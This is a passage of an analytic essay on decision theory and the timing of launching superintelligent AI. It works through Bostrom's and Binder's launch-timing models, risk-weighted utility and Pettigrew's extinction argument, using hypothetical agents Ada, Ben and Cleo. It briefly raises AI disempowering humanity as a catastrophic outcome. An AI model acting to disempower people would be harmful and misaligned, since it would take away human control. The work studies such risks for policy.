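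Each position therefore has consequences that are hard to accept. The examples against timid rankings seem strongest for goods such as lives saved. Bounded values do better with St Petersburg gambles and infinities, which they handle without contradiction.

### When there is no average to maximise

We can rank gambles by their expected value only if they have one, and the future may not. *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (Wilkinson 2026) illustrates this with the Pasadena game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. She wins 2 if heads comes on the first toss, loses 2 if it comes on the second, wins 8/3 on the third, loses 4 on the fourth, and so on. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the endless series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …. The running total approaches 0.69 in that order, but it can approach any number if the terms are added in a different order. The game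 therefore has no expected value, even though every possible payoff is finite.

Wilkinson argues that the distant future may resemble such a game. In his model, life spreads to many settlements that drift so far apart that a disaster in one cannot reach the others. Each settlement is at least as likely to found new ones as to die out. Life on average may turn out to be good or miserable. Extremely large futures are improbable, but their probability falls too slowly to offset their size. The good futures contribute an infinite positive amount to the expected value and the bad ones an infinite negative amount, so the expected value is undefined.

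Wilkinson acknowledges that the model is speculative, but the difficulty arises if it has any probability above zero. Mixing a gamble that has no average with ordinary prospects produces another gamble with no average. Ada then could not say that saving a child is better than doing nothing, or that two breakfast cereals are equally good.

She could avoid the problem by using a utility curve that flattens out for very good and very bad futures, because a value with both a ceiling and a floor always has a defined average. This gives people who care about scale a reason to be sensitive to risk even if they don't dislike it. Wilkinson shows that they have an alternative, which he calls Invariant Value Theory. It cuts the same small slice of probability from the best and worst ends of a gamble and averages what remains. If the average approaches a fixed number as the slices shrink towards zero,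 that number is the gamble's value. To compare two options, Wilkinson lines up their outcomes from worst to best and applies the same procedure to the differences.

One weakness of the method is that it violates independence, the standard axiom that mixing two options with the same third option should not change which is better. Trimming both ends equally might also seem arbitrary. Wilkinson answers that only equal trimming sets the value of a symmetrical gamble at its midpoint. He accepts that this method too might fail under more complicated models of the future.

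Invariant Value Theory gives the same results as ordinary averages wherever those averages exist, so Ada still plays double or nothing. In Wilkinson's model, the theory makes her more extreme. If the future is more likely to be good than bad, then any increase in the chance of reaching it, however slight, outweighs every finite benefit to people alive now. She would therefore delay launching advanced AI if waiting made such a future even slightly more likely, however much people alive now lost by the delay.

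### Caring about scale without following the average

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues that a theory of what is good determines which outcomes to hope for but leaves open how to pursue them under uncertainty. On this view, someone who values outcomes in proportion to their size need not rank gambles by their average value. His example is a birdwatcher who gets equal pleasure from every new species. She can visit one reserve and certainly see 49, or another for an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The average is one bird higher at the second reserve, but few people would call her irrational for choosing the first.

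The philosopher Lara Buchak developed the best-known theory that allows this choice, risk-weighted expected utility. It starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. A risk function r converts the probability into the weight. For a gamble with two outcomes, the formula is:

worst + r(p) × (best − worst)

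where p is the probability of the better outcome. If r(p) = p, this is the ordinary average. If r(p) = p², good outcomes get less weight than their probability and bad ones get more.

The head of the relief agency valued every life equally but refused a 60 percent chance of saving 200 people. She could be using r(p) = p², which makes the gamble worth 0.6² × 200, or 72 lives, fewer than the 100 she can save for certain. She would also turn down the 51 percent game, because it is worth 0.51² × 2, or about 0.52, and she already has 1. So believing that more is better without limit does not by itself commit someone to maximising the average.

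The relief director's caution has limits, though. As Beckstead and Thomas point out, r(p) is positive for every positive probability, so a large enough prize can justify any bet with some chance of success. At a 51 percent chance, she would play for a prize of about four Earths. For a billionfold gain, she would stake the world on about a one in 32,000 chance of survival, a break-even risk of 99.997 percent. Ada would accept a chance of one in a billion. The director's break-even risk is therefore much closer to Ada's than to Ben's, which is about 10 percent. Someone who wants to care about scale but refuse long odds however large the prize needs a ceiling on value as well as a risk function.

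### When caution favours extinction

Weighting bad outcomes more heavily makes people cautious about gambles, but it makes them cautious about extinction only if extinction is the worst thing that could happen. Pettigrew considers four possible futures and measures their value in years of extraordinarily happy human life. The last column of the table shows how much weight someone with a risk function of p^1.5 gives each future.

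| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion happy years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% |
| A billion miserable years | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

Suppose a donation lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 and makes the other three futures proportionally more likely. A risk-neutral person values this gain at about a billion very happy years of life, because the happy billion-year future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. The cautious person gives the miserable future almost five times the weight of the happy one, so she judges that making both more likely is worse overall. She would rather give the money to a hypothetical charity that painlessly ends humanity.

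The caution involved is moderate. With the same risk function, the birdwatcher would choose 36 species for certain over an even chance of 100 or none. Pettigrew finds that the result holds whatever the probability of extinction, but it is more sensitive to other assumptions. If art, science and other achievements made the happy future more than two and a half times as valuable, this person would switch to favouring survival, though a slightly more cautious person might not.

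The result also depends on how unlikely Pettigrew makes the happy future, because the function p^1.5 shrinks small probabilities far more than large ones. If the happy and miserable futures had chances of 10 percent and 0.1 percent, the happy one would still be 100 times as likely, but it would have about 21 times the weight of the miserable one. The same cautious person would then work to prevent extinction. Pettigrew's argument therefore has most force for people who think a long and flourishing future is very unlikely.

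Pettigrew also argues that people who are not cautious themselves should sometimes choose as if they were. In his example, eight roped climbers approach a dangerous stretch, and the leader has no time to consult the others. All of them value the summit and fear injury equally, but three would turn back and five would go on. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, so people who choose on behalf of others should give extra weight to the more cautious. Most people are averse to risk, and future generations probably will be too, which would extend his conclusion to everyone. He leaves open whether readers should accept that conclusion or reject one of the assumptions behind it.

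Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, explain the climbing case differently. The leader should turn back because she has a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent. This also explains why a doctor may carry out a risky but worthwhile operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even if she does not know how the patient feels about risk in general.

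Future people raise a further problem, because today's choices affect who will exist and what attitudes to risk they will have. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine a parent who can have a child now, whose life will be either very happy or very unhappy, or a different child later, whose life will certainly be satisfactory. The first child would grow up to dislike risk and the second to enjoy it. Whichever child the parent has, that child's attitude to risk implies that the parent should have made the other choice. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, likewise argues that no known way of combining people's attitudes to risk both respects those attitudes when the population is fixed and gives acceptable results when it can vary.

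These objections do not apply to someone who is cautious on her own account. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh show, however, that her caution can lead her to reject a chance to prevent a gamble she objects to. Suppose our planet and another each have a 70 percent chance of becoming a utopia, worth 100, and a 30 percent chance of becoming a dystopia, worth −100. Either both planets turn out well or both turn out badly. With r(p) = p², she would prefer both planets to be empty. Humanity could end itself now and leave the other planet to its gamble, which has a value of −2. Or it could wait for a technology that has an even chance of letting it empty the other planet too, and only then end itself. Waiting has a value of −15.5, so she prefers that humanity end itself now. The added possibility that both planets end up empty reduces the weight of the utopia from 0.49 to about 0.12, but that of the dystopia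 only from 0.51 to about 0.28.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's practical reply applies whatever a person's attitude to risk. Someone who fears a miserable future can work against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. Reducing that danger by a given amount is better if it makes good futures more likely than if it makes extinction more likely. A painless end to humanity is not available, because it would require everyone to stop having children. Realistic ways of hastening extinction include war, severe climate change and a rush towards advanced AI, any of which could instead leave people alive in worse conditions. AI might disempower humanity without killing it, for example. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether an early extinction would be better than a late one if those were the only options.

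## Would people who care only about those now alive take the risk?

People who care only about those now alive may have reason to accept more risk from AI than humanity as a whole should, even though they don't count the benefits to a vast future population. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* concluded in 2021 that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take even riskier ones. Humanity might last for millions of years without superintelligence, but nearly everyone now alive will die within a century unless medicine improves enormously, so they have less to lose from a failed launch than the species has. Bostrom's 2026 working paper calculates how much risk this could justify.

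### Forty years against 1,400

The simplest version offers a choice between launching now and never launching. Bostrom's 40 years without superintelligence are life expectancy at birth, about 73, minus the world's median age, a little over 30. His 1,400 years with it are one divided by 0.0007, the yearly risk of death for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. A launch with a probability p of failure therefore raises life expectancy whenever

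(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any p below about 97 percent. The limit would be lower if people had less to gain. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, it would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life also became twice as good.

This calculation is linear in years of life, so the value behind it isn't satiable. Someone who holds this value reasons as Ada does, but counts years of life for people who already exist. Jones's AI, which only doubled life expectancy, could justify a risk of about 25 percent for the same reason. Mildly diminishing returns make little difference to a now-or-never choice. With Bostrom's γ of 0.26 for years of life, the limit on acceptable risk is still about 93 percent.

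### Waiting for a safer launch

People may be able to launch later, when safety research has lowered the risk. Bostrom's next model finds the launch date that gives people now alive the longest life expectancy. Before a launch, a fraction m₀ = 1/40 of them, or 2.5 percent, die each year. After a successful launch, the fraction is m₁ = 1/1,400. The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and shrinks by a fixed proportion each year, so a launch after t years carries a risk of p(t) = p₀e^(−rt). If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. Life expectancy is then:

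E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p(t)) × 1/m₁

The first term is the number of years people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the product of the chance of being alive at the launch, the chance that it succeeds, and the 1,400 years that follow.

E(t) is highest when waiting slightly longer would gain as much as it costs. We can measure both in long lives per year of waiting. The gain is r × p from the lower risk, plus m₁ for the extra year of ordinary life. The cost is m₀ × (1 − p), because a fraction m₀ of people die who would have had a 1 − p chance of surviving the launch. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives L, the level of risk at which to launch:

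L = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

The time it takes for the risk to fall from p₀ to L is:

t = (1/r) × ln(p₀/L)

If p₀ is already at or below L, people should launch immediately.

When risk falls by 10 percent a year, L is 0.0243/0.130, or 18.6 percent. An initial risk of 20 percent falls to that level in about eight months, and one of 50 percent in 9.4 years. At 18.6 percent, waiting another year would lower the risk by about 2 percentage points, but about 2 percent of people who would have survived the launch would die during the wait.

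The highest risk worth taking has thus dropped from 97 percent to under 19 percent, although the model still counts every year of life equally. People who decline to launch now can still get the long life later, at better odds, if they are still alive, whereas in the now-or-never choice they gave it up for good. The length of that life now hardly affects the decision. If success brought a million years of life instead of 1,400, the wait from an initial risk of 50 percent would shorten only from 9.4 years to 9.1.

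The speed of safety progress matters much more. From an initial risk of 50 percent, people should launch at once if the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, because too many would die while waiting for a small improvement. They should wait 9.4 years if it falls by 10 percent a year, 3.9 years if it falls by 50 percent and 1.7 years if it falls by 90 percent. The longest waits come when progress is fast enough to be worth waiting for but too slow to make the risk small soon. If there is no progress, waiting is pointless and the 97 percent limit applies again.

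### Discounting and diminishing returns

Bostrom then adds further assumptions, keeping the earlier ones each time. The table shows the results when risk falls by 10 percent a year.

| Assumption added | Wait from 20% risk | Wait from 50% risk | Risk left at launch, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: every year counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Discounting at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15% |
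| Life after launch is twice as good | none | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Diminishing returns (γ = 0.26) | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 21% |

The discounting here is pure time preference. At 3 percent a year, the 1,400-year life is worth about 33 years lived today and the ordinary 40-year life about 18. Even an endless life would be worth only slightly more than 33, so the ordinary life already has more than half the maximum possible value. The highest acceptable risk for a now-or-never launch therefore falls from 97 percent to about 44 percent, a much larger drop than the γ of 0.26 produced.

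But discounting can also shorten the wait. Someone who expects a much better life after launch and cares less about later years has a reason to want that life soon. If life after launch is twice as good and the risk starts at 50 percent, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about 9.2 years without discounting and 6.7 years with discounting at 3 percent.

When people can wait for the risk to fall, the promise of a better life after launch cannot justify launching immediately at every level of risk, as it could if the choice were now or never. The better that life would be, the more people lose by delaying, but also the more they lose if the launch goes wrong. At the 3 percent discount rate, with risk falling by 10 percent a year, they should wait if the risk is above about 34 percent, however good life after launch would be.

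If the risk starts at 50 percent, diminishing returns lengthen the wait by less than two years. A curve with γ = 0.26 has no ceiling, so the value it describes is some way from satiable. Bostrom also tests an exponential curve, which has a ceiling, and gets broadly similar dates because the ceiling is far away. It lies at about 250 years of life at today's quality, after discounting, and an ordinary remaining life provides only about 7 percent of that value. For a now-or-never launch, the highest acceptable risk is about 69 percent under this curve, compared with 61 percent under the curve with γ = 0.26. A person whose values have a ceiling can therefore, like Cleo, still take very large risks to get nearer to it.

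Bostrom's γ of 0.26 measures how quickly extra years of life lose value, while the γ of 2 or 3 in Jones's examples measures how quickly extra consumption loses value within a year. The two figures therefore don't conflict. On Jones's curve with γ = 2, doubling an average American's consumption raises the value of each year by about 8 percent. With a γ of 0.26 for years, doubling the length of a life raises its value by about 67 percent. Extra money in a given year is spent on things that matter less, whereas an extra year brings new days with family and friends. Bostrom cites work by Hall and Jones that uses the same difference to explain why societies spend a larger share of their income on health as they grow richer.

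A person can therefore be like Ben about money and closer to Ada about time. How far this extends is uncertain because nobody has lived for centuries, so the estimates of γ for years of life come from people thinking about ordinary lifespans.

### Is seventy years enough?

On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about seventy is bad, but living far beyond that age is not much better than reaching it. A person is like a cup that can hold only so much life, so this value is satiable in years.

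Suppose a 30-year-old holds the view and is sure of reaching 70. If a launch would lengthen her life without improving it, she should accept almost no risk. If it would make each year twice as good, she would be risking 40 ordinary years for 40 years worth double, so the highest risk she should accept in a now-or-never launch would be 50 percent. If she instead thought that life today was already 90 percent as good as it could be, her limit would be 10 percent, the same as Ben's. A ceiling on the length of life therefore doesn't make her as cautious as Ben unless she is also nearly satisfied with its quality.

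An 80-year-old has already had a full life and loses little if the launch of an advanced AI fails, so most of the danger falls on the young, who might miss years they could otherwise expect. Someone who gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore side with the young. Bostrom concludes that the best launch date would be significantly later on this view, but he gives no figures.

He rejects the view because he thinks it confuses old age with the illness, loneliness and loss of independence that now come with it. If people could be healthy and vigorous at 90, with their friends still alive, he sees no reason why their years should stop mattering. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that life doesn't lose its value at seventy, even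 in poor health. It is much weaker evidence about whether a person's five-hundredth year would be worth as much as their eightieth, which matters for valuing a 1,400-year life.

### Why pause just before the launch?

The waiting formula assumes that risk falls at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks progress would be faster once a system capable of superintelligence existed, because researchers could study and test the system itself and use it in their work. He expects the easiest improvements to come first.

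In one of his scenarios, such a system already exists. The risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 percent a year for another five years, and 2 percent a year after that. An initial risk of 50 percent would fall to about 35 percent after 3.6 months, 26 percent after 1.3 years and 20 percent after 6.3 years. With the discounting, better life and diminishing returns from the last row of the table, the best pause for that initial risk is 1.3 years. Five more years would lower the risk by only 6 more percentage points, and about 12 percent of people would die in that time. The best pause is 3.6 months if the initial risk is 5 percent and 6.3 years if it is 80 percent, so all three pauses end when the risk starts to fall more slowly.

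If researchers learn most after the system exists, it can also make sense to build it sooner. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the system quickly and then take their time before launching it. In another scenario, the system is five years away and risk falls by 10 percent a year until then. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the best plan is to build the system immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch it 3.7 years before it would otherwise have been ready. If the risk starts at 80 percent, there is no reason to hurry, and the best plan includes a three-year pause at the end.

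This advice depends on rates of progress that he chose for illustration. If having the system did not speed up safety research, there would be no reason to reach it early and much less reason to save the pause until the end.

Developers could decide when to launch using a rule based on safety tests instead of a fixed date. In a further model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and researchers test it each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30 percent risk of catastrophe fails the test 30 percent of the time, so a single pass is weak evidence of safety, but repeated failures show that a system is very dangerous. In the scenario where the capability is five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In some other scenarios, it leads to earlier launches at slightly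 higher average risk, because good results make further waiting unnecessary. Tests help only if the people in charge are willing to delay after a failure.

The best length of pause also depends on the death rate. Suppose the yearly death rate fell to 1 in 1,400 without superintelligence, perhaps through treatments for ageing. In the scenario where the system already exists, the best pause with a starting risk of 50 percent would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to almost 15 if the discount rate were 1.5 percent instead of 3. If the death rate doubled because AI just short of superintelligence had made the world more dangerous, the best pause with a starting risk of 80 percent would fall from 6.3 years to 2.6. Bostrom thinks a sudden change for the worse is more likely than one for the better. He does not estimate the chance of defeating ageing without superintelligence, though a good chance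 would be a strong reason to wait.

### The old, the sick and the poor

People differ widely in how many years they have left, even if the average is 40. Setting m₀ separately for each person in the waiting formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters. When risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, someone with about 10 years left should want to launch after four months, at a risk of 48 percent. Someone with about 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years, until the risk is 13 percent. Both may value years of life in the same way, but the older person is less likely to live long enough to benefit from a safer launch.

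People whose lives are hard have less to lose and more to gain. With a 3 percent discount rate and the same falling risk, someone whose life would not improve in quality should wait 11.3 years, while someone whose life would become ten times better should wait only about four.

Many moral theories give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, a position called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that it favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor gain most from one. People in the poorest countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones, even though their populations are younger, because their life expectancy is so much lower.

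Affection for relatives can also affect when people want advanced AI to be launched. A grandmother may want a later launch than would suit her because her grandchildren have more time to wait, while they may want an earlier one so that she lives to see it. Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out.

### How a pause can backfire

In these models, someone picks a launch date. In practice, nobody controls it, and trying to delay AI could do harm even if a well-run delay would be worthwhile. Bostrom lists many ways this could happen.

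A pause might be badly timed or badly designed. If it came too early, people might decide that it had been pointless and refuse another when it mattered. Poor regulation could create paperwork that takes time away from safety work. If hardware and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance in a sudden and more dangerous jump once the pause ended, and society would have had less experience with weaker systems. A temporary pause could also become permanent, because each new group of leaders might be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades.

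Developers could also avoid the rules by moving to less cooperative countries or working in secret. An exemption for national security could shift AI into the military, with less public oversight and a greater danger of coups. Countries that signed an agreement might cheat or accuse each other of cheating, and strict enforcement could require powers that push the world towards totalitarianism.

Even campaigning for a pause could do harm. It could draw governments' attention to the strategic value of AI and intensify their rivalry. AI companies might unite against safety researchers, some campaigners might turn to violence, and if no disaster followed the campaign's warnings, later warnings would be less credible. A pause that worked might still cause a recession, and it would leave the world exposed for longer to dangers that better AI could reduce, including those from existing AI.

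Bostrom gives no probabilities for these dangers, so his list cannot show that pausing does more harm than good. He also mentions a possible benefit, that governments might fund more safety research as an alternative to stopping. The dangers vary with the kind of pause. He most favours a leading developer using its lead to take extra precautions, since that pause needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he notes that leads are currently a few months at most. A government moratorium could last longer but brings more of the dangers above. A worldwide ban with effective inspections might prevent secret or military projects, but it would be the most likely to become permanent. As an intermediate option, the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time.

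### What the calculation leaves out

Bostrom says in a footnote that his probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. Critics of the paper concluded from this that, in the simple model, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is exactly as bad as killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the certain killing monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble is worse, because the survivors of the killing could rebuild.

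Bostrom replied that the model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, and that he did not mean to call a 97 percent risk acceptable. His later models add some factors it omits, such as diminishing returns. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, and that some egalitarians object to such unequal results even when everyone faces the same odds. These are good reasons not to treat the two plans as morally identical, but none of his models includes them, and launching is still the better choice in his later models in many cases where the risk is around 20 percent.

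People who care mainly about the living may also care whether humanity survives after they die. A modest concern for future generations can delay the launch considerably. If the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, people in the linear model maximize their life expectancy, at about 910 years, by waiting 9.4 years. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that life expectancy for future generations, they could wait almost 20 years, and the risk at launch would drop from 19 percent to about 6 percent.

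Bostrom agreed that people have such concerns but said that they belong in a separate, impersonal analysis, which he had put off. He added that governments behave more as if they cared about present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live, and spending patterns support him. But governments also plan for nuclear waste that will outlast everyone now alive, and caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none. In the model, the end of humanity matters only because of the people it would kill.

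This calculation also assumes that nothing worse than death could happen to people now alive. But superintelligence could, for example, leave them under the permanent control of a cruel ruler, and medicine that extended good lives could also extend miserable ones. If failure meant 1,400 years of misery, each as bad as a year after a successful launch would be good, the highest acceptable risk of failure for a now-or-never launch would fall from 97 percent to just under 49 percent.

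In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects to the framing as well as the assumptions. He thinks the restriction to existing people works as a "deniability clause", which lets Bostrom disown reckless advice while policymakers take it literally. He also points out that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. He says that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but that developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch. The comparison with surgery makes the omission more noticeable, since a heart patient normally decides whether to have the operation.

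Bostrom has answered similar criticisms by saying that the harms and benefits of a launch can be assessed separately from who should decide. He defends studying one moral view at a time, as he did in earlier papers that gave great weight to future generations. The new paper says that its analysis does not by itself support any policy, but he conceded that people may well quote it carelessly.

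## Which values favour a pause, and for how long?

Ada would accept a 99.9999999 percent risk of catastrophe if humanity had to launch advanced AI now or never, because without it she would lose nearly everything she hopes for. If humanity could launch later, she might want to wait for decades, since she would lose only as much of the future as the delay used up or endangered.

Suppose a launch would carry a 20 percent risk today and 10 percent after a pause. Pausing would then raise Ada's chance of reaching a vast future from 80 to 90 percent. The size of that future affects both options equally, so it no longer gives her a reason to hurry. How long she should wait depends on how fast the risk falls and what might go wrong in the meantime.

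### What a delay costs

Values like Ada's seem at first to favour haste. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many lives humanity forgoes while the stars of the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies that includes our own, go unused. He assumed 10¹³ stars, each able to power computers that perform 10⁴² operations a second, and allowed 10¹⁷ operations a second for a human brain. If minds can run on computers, that is enough for about 10³⁸ human lives a century, so humanity forgoes roughly 10²⁹ lives with every second of delay. If everyone is biological, with ten billion people around each star, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

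Bostrom nevertheless concludes that people with such values should put safety far ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and nobody can realistically change the date of space settlement by more than years or decades. A delay would therefore lose a tiny fraction of the total possible value, while an existential catastrophe would lose nearly all of it. He estimates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years, since 1 percent of even one billion years is 10 million.

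Ord's figures for the expanding universe support this. Each year of delay puts about three more galaxies permanently out of reach, or roughly one five-billionth of everything a civilisation could get to. At that rate, losing 1 percent would take 50 million years. Many writers now use Bostrom's phrase "astronomical waste" for the loss from never settling space. *Astronomical waste*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry on the term, suggests calling that loss "astronomical stakes" and keeping the original phrase for the loss from delay.

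Bostrom states two conditions for his argument. One person's welfare must not count for less because many other people are also happy, or because it comes later. He says the conclusion still holds if a significant part of what matters meets the first condition and later welfare is discounted only mildly. Ben's value doesn't meet the first condition at all. He sees almost no loss in the empty galaxies, so they give him even less reason to hurry than they give Ada.

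People who count only those now alive cannot wait as long, since a launch after everyone now alive has died would benefit no one they count. If no one now alive will live to enjoy the resources of space, Bostrom says, extinction is bad for them mainly because it would take about 40 years of life from each person, a disaster comparable to world poverty or disease. If there is even a 1 percent chance that some of them will enjoy those resources, they may have astronomically more to lose. How much more depends on whether extra resources keep improving a life. Bostrom observed that Bill Gates did not seem dramatically better off than many people with far less money, but he thought future technology might turn resources into much longer lives and greater mental powers.

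### Binder's timing model

The 10-million-year figure holds only if nothing else goes wrong during the delay. If humanity faces a 0.1 percent background risk of extinction each year, raising the chance of a successful launch from 80 to 81 percent is worth a delay of only about 12 years. For Ada, the chance that humanity dies out during the delay matters far more than the loss of galaxies that move out of reach.

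A simple model by Binder, which Bostrom lists among earlier work on the question, finds the best time to launch in these circumstances. Humanity can launch a superintelligent system whenever it likes. A successful launch brings it to safety for good, and a failed one causes extinction. All successes count as equally good, nothing that happens before the launch counts, and no outcome is worse than extinction. The only goal is therefore to maximise the chance of success:

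W(t) = e^(−ht) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))

The first factor is the chance of surviving t years at a background risk of h a year. The second is the chance that a launch then succeeds, if the AI risk starts at p₀ and falls at a rate r. Waiting helps as long as the second factor grows by a larger percentage each year than the first one shrinks. The two rates are equal when the AI risk has fallen to

p = h / (h + r)

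In Binder's example, the background risk is 0.1 percent a year and the AI risk falls by 10 percent a year, so r is about 0.105. Humanity should then launch when the AI risk falls to 0.94 percent, which takes about 29 years if it starts at 20 percent. The last column of the table applies Bostrom's formula for the life expectancy of people now alive to the same launches.

| Wait | AI risk at launch | Humanity's chance of success | Life expectancy of people now alive |
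|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80.0% | 1,120 years |
| 8 months | 18.6% | 81.3% | 1,121 years |
| 10 years | 7.0% | 92.1% | 1,023 years |
| 29 years | 0.9% | 96.2% | 692 years |
| 100 years | under 0.001% | 90.5% | 152 years |

Both columns describe linear values, one for the whole future and one for years of life. They peak 28 years apart because waiting carries a different risk for each. Humanity faces a 0.1 percent risk of extinction each year, but in Bostrom's model 2.5 percent of living people die of ordinary causes each year. Ada also loses little by waiting too long. A launch after 200 years still gives humanity a slightly better chance than launching today, although hardly anyone now alive would have a chance of seeing it.

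The eight-month figure probably overstates how much people now alive should hurry. Bostrom applies the 2.5 percent death rate from the first year, but at 170,000 deaths a day, only about 0.8 percent of the world's people now die each year. At that rate, his formula gives a wait of about 11 years. The true wait would be somewhat shorter, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. The two values still favour different waits, but the gap is probably nearer to two decades than to three.

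### How sensitive is the 29-year figure?

Binder's numbers are illustrations, and the best wait changes a good deal with them. Each row below changes one assumption.

| Assumption changed | Best wait | AI risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 years | 0.9% |
| Background risk is 1% a year | 8 years | 8.7% |
| Background risk is 0.01% a year | 51 years | 0.09% |
| AI risk falls by 2% a year | 72 years | 4.7% |
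| AI risk falls by 50% a year | 7 years | 0.1% |
| Future value discounted at 1% a year | 7 years | 9.5% |
| No background risk, only the loss of galaxies | 175 years | 2 in a billion |

The last row shows why being willing to wait millions of years for safety doesn't lead to a pause that long. After 175 years at this rate of progress, almost no risk is left to remove. If the AI risk fell by less than about 0.4 percent a year, Ada should launch at once, because she would lose more to background risk than she gained by waiting. She should also launch at once if she discounted the future at 3 percent a year.

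If background risk never falls towards zero, humanity will eventually die out unless it launches a superintelligence. Binder points out that humanity should therefore launch at some point, however dangerous the system is. This conclusion assumes that only superintelligence can end the danger. If better treaties or defences against pandemics could make the world safe without it, Ada could favour a much longer pause.

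Background risk might also rise, and Bostrom expects it to as other powerful technologies appear. He cites Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that the world may be in a "time of perils", when it can build doomsday weapons but is not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. If so, faster growth could improve humanity's long-run chances even if it increased the risk for a while. A pause that stopped only AI would let the other dangers grow, and if they reached 1 percent a year, Ada's best wait would shrink to the eight years in the table.

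Binder warns that sharing a safety technique could increase existential risk by lowering the danger to a level that a self-interested developer would accept but humanity as a whole should not. This can happen only if the developer would otherwise have waited a long time to launch. If the risk was falling anyway, the developer would soon have launched at the highest risk it was willing to take, and the technique would have made that launch safer.

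### Would Ben wait longer?

Binder's model treats the years before a launch as worthless, which is close to Ada's view. Ben thinks they are already 90 percent as good as the years after a success. If he adds up the value of every year that civilisation lasts, and superintelligence would make those years better but leave background risk at 0.1 percent, he should launch when the AI risk falls to 0.094 percent, a tenth of Ada's level. At a 10 percent annual decline, a tenfold fall takes 22 years, so Ben would wait about 51 years, compared with Ada's 29. Cleo, who values the present at a tenth of her ceiling, would wait about 30.

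Ben and Ada would agree much more closely on how long to wait if superintelligence also protected civilisation. If it cut background risk to a tenth, civilisation would last 10,000 years on average instead of 1,000, and Ben would wait only about 30 years. His value caps how good a year can be but not how many good years count, so he has nearly as much reason as Ada to want civilisation to last. If a few good centuries were enough for him, he would not have this reason to launch.

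### What if the pause never ends?

These models assume that somebody will launch when the time comes. Let q be the probability that a pause becomes permanent, and suppose again that it would otherwise lower the risk of a launch from 20 to 10 percent. If a successful launch is worth 1, launching now is worth 0.8. Pausing is worth

(1 − q) × 0.9 + q × v

where v is the value of today's world as a share of success. For Ada, v is practically zero, so she should pause only if (1 − q) × 0.9 is more than 0.8, which means that q must be below about 11 percent.

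Ben's v is 0.9, so a pause that never ends is worth 0.9 to him. If the pause does end, a launch at 10 percent risk is also worth 0.9. The pause is therefore worth 0.9 to him whatever q is, and he prefers it to an immediate launch even if the pause is certain to be permanent.

| Today's world as a share of success | Highest acceptable chance that the pause is permanent |
|---|---|
| Almost nothing (Ada) | 11% |
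| 10% (Cleo) | 12.5% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 70% | 50% |
| 80% or more (Ben is at 90%) | any |

Ada and Ben may therefore campaign for the same pause but disagree about its terms. Ada would want an expiry date or a clear test for ending the pause, and might vote against it without one. Cleo would side with Ada. Ben could regard such clauses as a needless weakness, since they might allow a launch before he was ready for it.

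The calculation leaves out any harm done during the pause. It assumes that everyone obeys the pause, and that a permanently paused world stays as good as today's and escapes every other catastrophe. If such a world instead had a 50 percent chance of being destroyed before it could provide any of the good Ben expects from it, it would be worth only 0.45 to him, and he too would have an upper limit on q, at about 22 percent. He would have some limit whenever that chance of destruction exceeded 11 percent. His indifference to a permanent pause thus depends on his confidence that the world would survive and stay as good as it is without superintelligence.

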